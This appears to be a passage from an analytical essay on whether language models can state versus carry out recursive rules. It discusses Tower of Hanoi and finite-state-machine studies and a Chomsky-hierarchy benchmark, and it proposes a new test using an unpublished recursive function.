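Progress is clearer on Checkers Jumping. The accuracy of the models the Apple group tested collapsed at 4 checkers a side, which takes 24 moves. With the strategy in the prompt and Pushkin and Abbé's method of checking disputed moves, o4-mini solved most puzzles with 13 a side, which take 195 moves. The model, the prompt and the procedure all differed between the two studies, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.

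### Recall on one side, memory on the other

A model that writes the Hanoi function may just be recalling it. Shojaee and colleagues give this as one reason for not letting their models run code, and compare the restriction to a teacher banning software in a mathematics exam to find out what the student understands. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a language model by itself when chatbots already have a tool for running code. That is a fair question about a system's usefulness, but when Python runs the function, Python keeps the stack, so the result doesn't show whether the model could have kept it.

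A model that fails to trace the function may lack only working memory. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between describing a procedure and carrying it out the "knowing-doing gap", and notes that people have it too. Most of us can explain long division but might still get 12345 ÷ 42 wrong.

The comparison with long division supports the models less than it first appears. Someone who slips in long division usually does better with pencil and paper, and these models had plenty of room to write out intermediate steps. If they had the rule and lacked only memory, they should have been able to write down the position after each move and read it back.

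### When the prompt contains every rule

One way to test whether a model can follow rules without relying on recall is to invent the rules. Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, gave models a complete finite-state machine in the prompt, with rules such as "From cat, on action red, go to desk". The words were arbitrary, so a model couldn't guess a rule from their meaning. On each turn the model received an action and had to name the new state.

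Turn accuracy, like the per-turn score that Sinha and colleagues used, counts a step as correct if it follows from the previous state, even when that state is wrong. Task accuracy measures whether the model is still on the correct path. Larger models did better on both, but even the best Qwen model in the main comparison reached only about 50% task accuracy.

Surprisingly, Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse on one of two machines with 80 rules each. It stayed at 100% task accuracy over 50 steps on the machine with 40 states and 2 actions, but fell to about 50% on the one with 2 states and 40 actions. Samiei and colleagues think the model struggled to find the right rule among 40 similar ones for the same state. This can't be the full explanation, because the first machine also has 40 rules that share the same action.

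The 50% figure is also hard to interpret because the paper defines task accuracy in two ways. It first defines it as naming the true state on a given turn, then adds that every earlier turn must be right as well. With two states, 50% is no better than guessing under the first definition, but under the second it would mean the model got about 98.6% of its turns right.

Another of their tests bears on working memory. Accuracy collapsed when a turn contained two actions instead of one, but much of it returned when the model could write out its reasoning first. The rules were the same in both versions, so the models could evidently apply them but had trouble keeping track of the state between actions. The task is still far from recursion, since a finite-state machine needs no stack.

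### Scoring understanding and execution separately

Formal grammars involve recursion. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them, from a fixed set of states, through a stack, to an unlimited workspace. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 tasks across these levels, about 85% of them new. For example, a model might have to simulate a machine on a short string and report the number of steps and the final state.

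The best model, o3, got every part of the answer right on 27.8% of tasks, and GPT-5 did so on 20%. To find out why models failed, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate wrong answers from 1 to 5. One rating was for interpreting the terminology correctly and another for applying the machine's rules:

| Model | Tasks fully correct | Terminology | Applying the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 23.5% | 4.38 | 3.98 |
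| Kimi K2 | 20.9% | 4.30 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.9% | 4.09 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.5% | 4.26 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 4.09 | 3.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0% | 3.76 | 2.96 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that models understand the rules but fail to execute them. The ratings only weakly support this. The judge was one of the models under test, though it didn't give itself the highest marks. It had solved only an eighth of the tasks, so it may often have been unable to tell whether another model had applied a rule correctly. It also rated only wrong answers, in which execution mistakes are bound to be common. And using a term such as "accepting state" correctly is much easier than stating what a particular machine does.

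Some failures may come from flawed questions. In the paper's sample task, the machine has two rules for the same state and symbol. The program that checks the answers chooses between them using information the rules don't mention, such as the direction of travel. A model that followed the rules as written couldn't determine which one to apply.

Repeated attempts are more informative than the ratings. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right 12.5% of the time on average, but it found the right answer at least once in 32 attempts on 39.1% of tasks. On some tasks it could reach the right answer, but only unreliably, which is more like making inconsistent mistakes than following a fixed wrong rule. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the gap between the two percentages, since some answers are only small numbers or a choice between "accept" and "reject".

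### Is stating the rule enough?

Lawsen takes a correct program as proof that a model understands the solution, but it is only some evidence. The function covers every number of disks in a few lines, which makes it the kind of finite rule that Chomsky meant by competence. But a printed textbook can contain the same lines without knowing how to solve the puzzle.

Shojaee and colleagues look for evidence of knowledge in the steps instead. An advantage is that a long run of a new program is hard to recall from memory. But people would often fail by this standard, and a correct list of moves doesn't have to come from recursion. Anyone can solve the Tower of Hanoi by moving the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only other legal move in between. A model that did this could list all 255 moves without using the recursive rule.

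It is probably too strict to say that a model knows the recursion only if it can both write the program and trace it. Native speakers would fail a similar standard, since they follow the grammar of their language without being able to state it, yet their knowledge was Chomsky's main example of competence.

It seems more useful to treat stating a rule and following it as separate abilities and ask whether they are connected. A model might have memorized the Hanoi function and, separately, the lists of moves for small towers. It would then predict the same moves even if the function were changed. When Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues made small changes to familiar functions, DeepSeek-Coder-33B often gave the output of the original, whereas o3-mini almost always followed the new code. So o3-mini's predictions depended on the rule it was given, at least for short functions.

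### A test with new functions

A fairer test would use recursive functions that nobody has published, such as this one:

```python
def vek(xs):
    if xs == []: return []
    if xs[0] % 2 == 0: return vek(xs[1:]) + [xs[0]]
    return [xs[0]] + vek(xs[1:])
```

The function `vek` puts each odd number before the result for the rest of the list and each even number after it, so `vek([4, 7, 2, 5])` returns `[7, 5, 2, 4]`. A model tracing the function can write down each odd number as soon as it reaches it, but can add each even number only after the inner calls have finished.

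To test whether a model can state the rule, an experimenter would describe it in English, ask for a program, and run that program on new lists. A harder version would give only examples of inputs and outputs. To test a single step, the experimenter would supply the inner result, for instance that `vek([7, 2, 5])` returns `[7, 5, 2]`, and ask for `vek([4, 7, 2, 5])`. Finally, the experimenter would ask for the result of a whole run. A Python script can check all the answers, so no other model has to judge them.

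The whole-run test can distinguish trouble with memory from trouble with length. Every list of eight numbers leads to nine calls and an answer of eight numbers, but the share of even numbers determines how many calls have to wait with unfinished work. If accuracy falls as that share rises, the model has trouble keeping track of unfinished work. If accuracy falls only when the lists get longer, the number of steps is a more likely cause.

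| Writes the program | Does one step | Does the whole run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Only for small cases | The model can apply the rule but loses track of the run |
| Yes | No | No | It can turn a description into code without being able to use the code |
| No | Yes | Yes | It can follow the rule but not formulate it, like a native speaker |
| Only for well-known functions | No | Only for well-known functions | It is recalling programs and their outputs |

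In the first case, the experimenter could let the model keep a written list of waiting numbers and see whether its accuracy recovers. As a control, the experimenter should give the model the same kind of list without the function. If the model still answers correctly, the list itself reveals the rule.

The experimenter should also change the function after the model has written it, for example by making odd numbers wait instead of even ones. `vek([4, 7, 2, 5])` should then return `[4, 2, 5, 7]`. A model that still gives the old answer isn't using the new code.

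Even a new function can have a shortcut. `vek` always returns the odd numbers in their original order, followed by the even numbers in reverse, so a model could use this pattern to answer without tracing the calls. One remedy is to add a line that reverses the inner result whenever the first number is 0. The order of the answer then depends on where the zeros fall, which makes a shortcut much harder to find.
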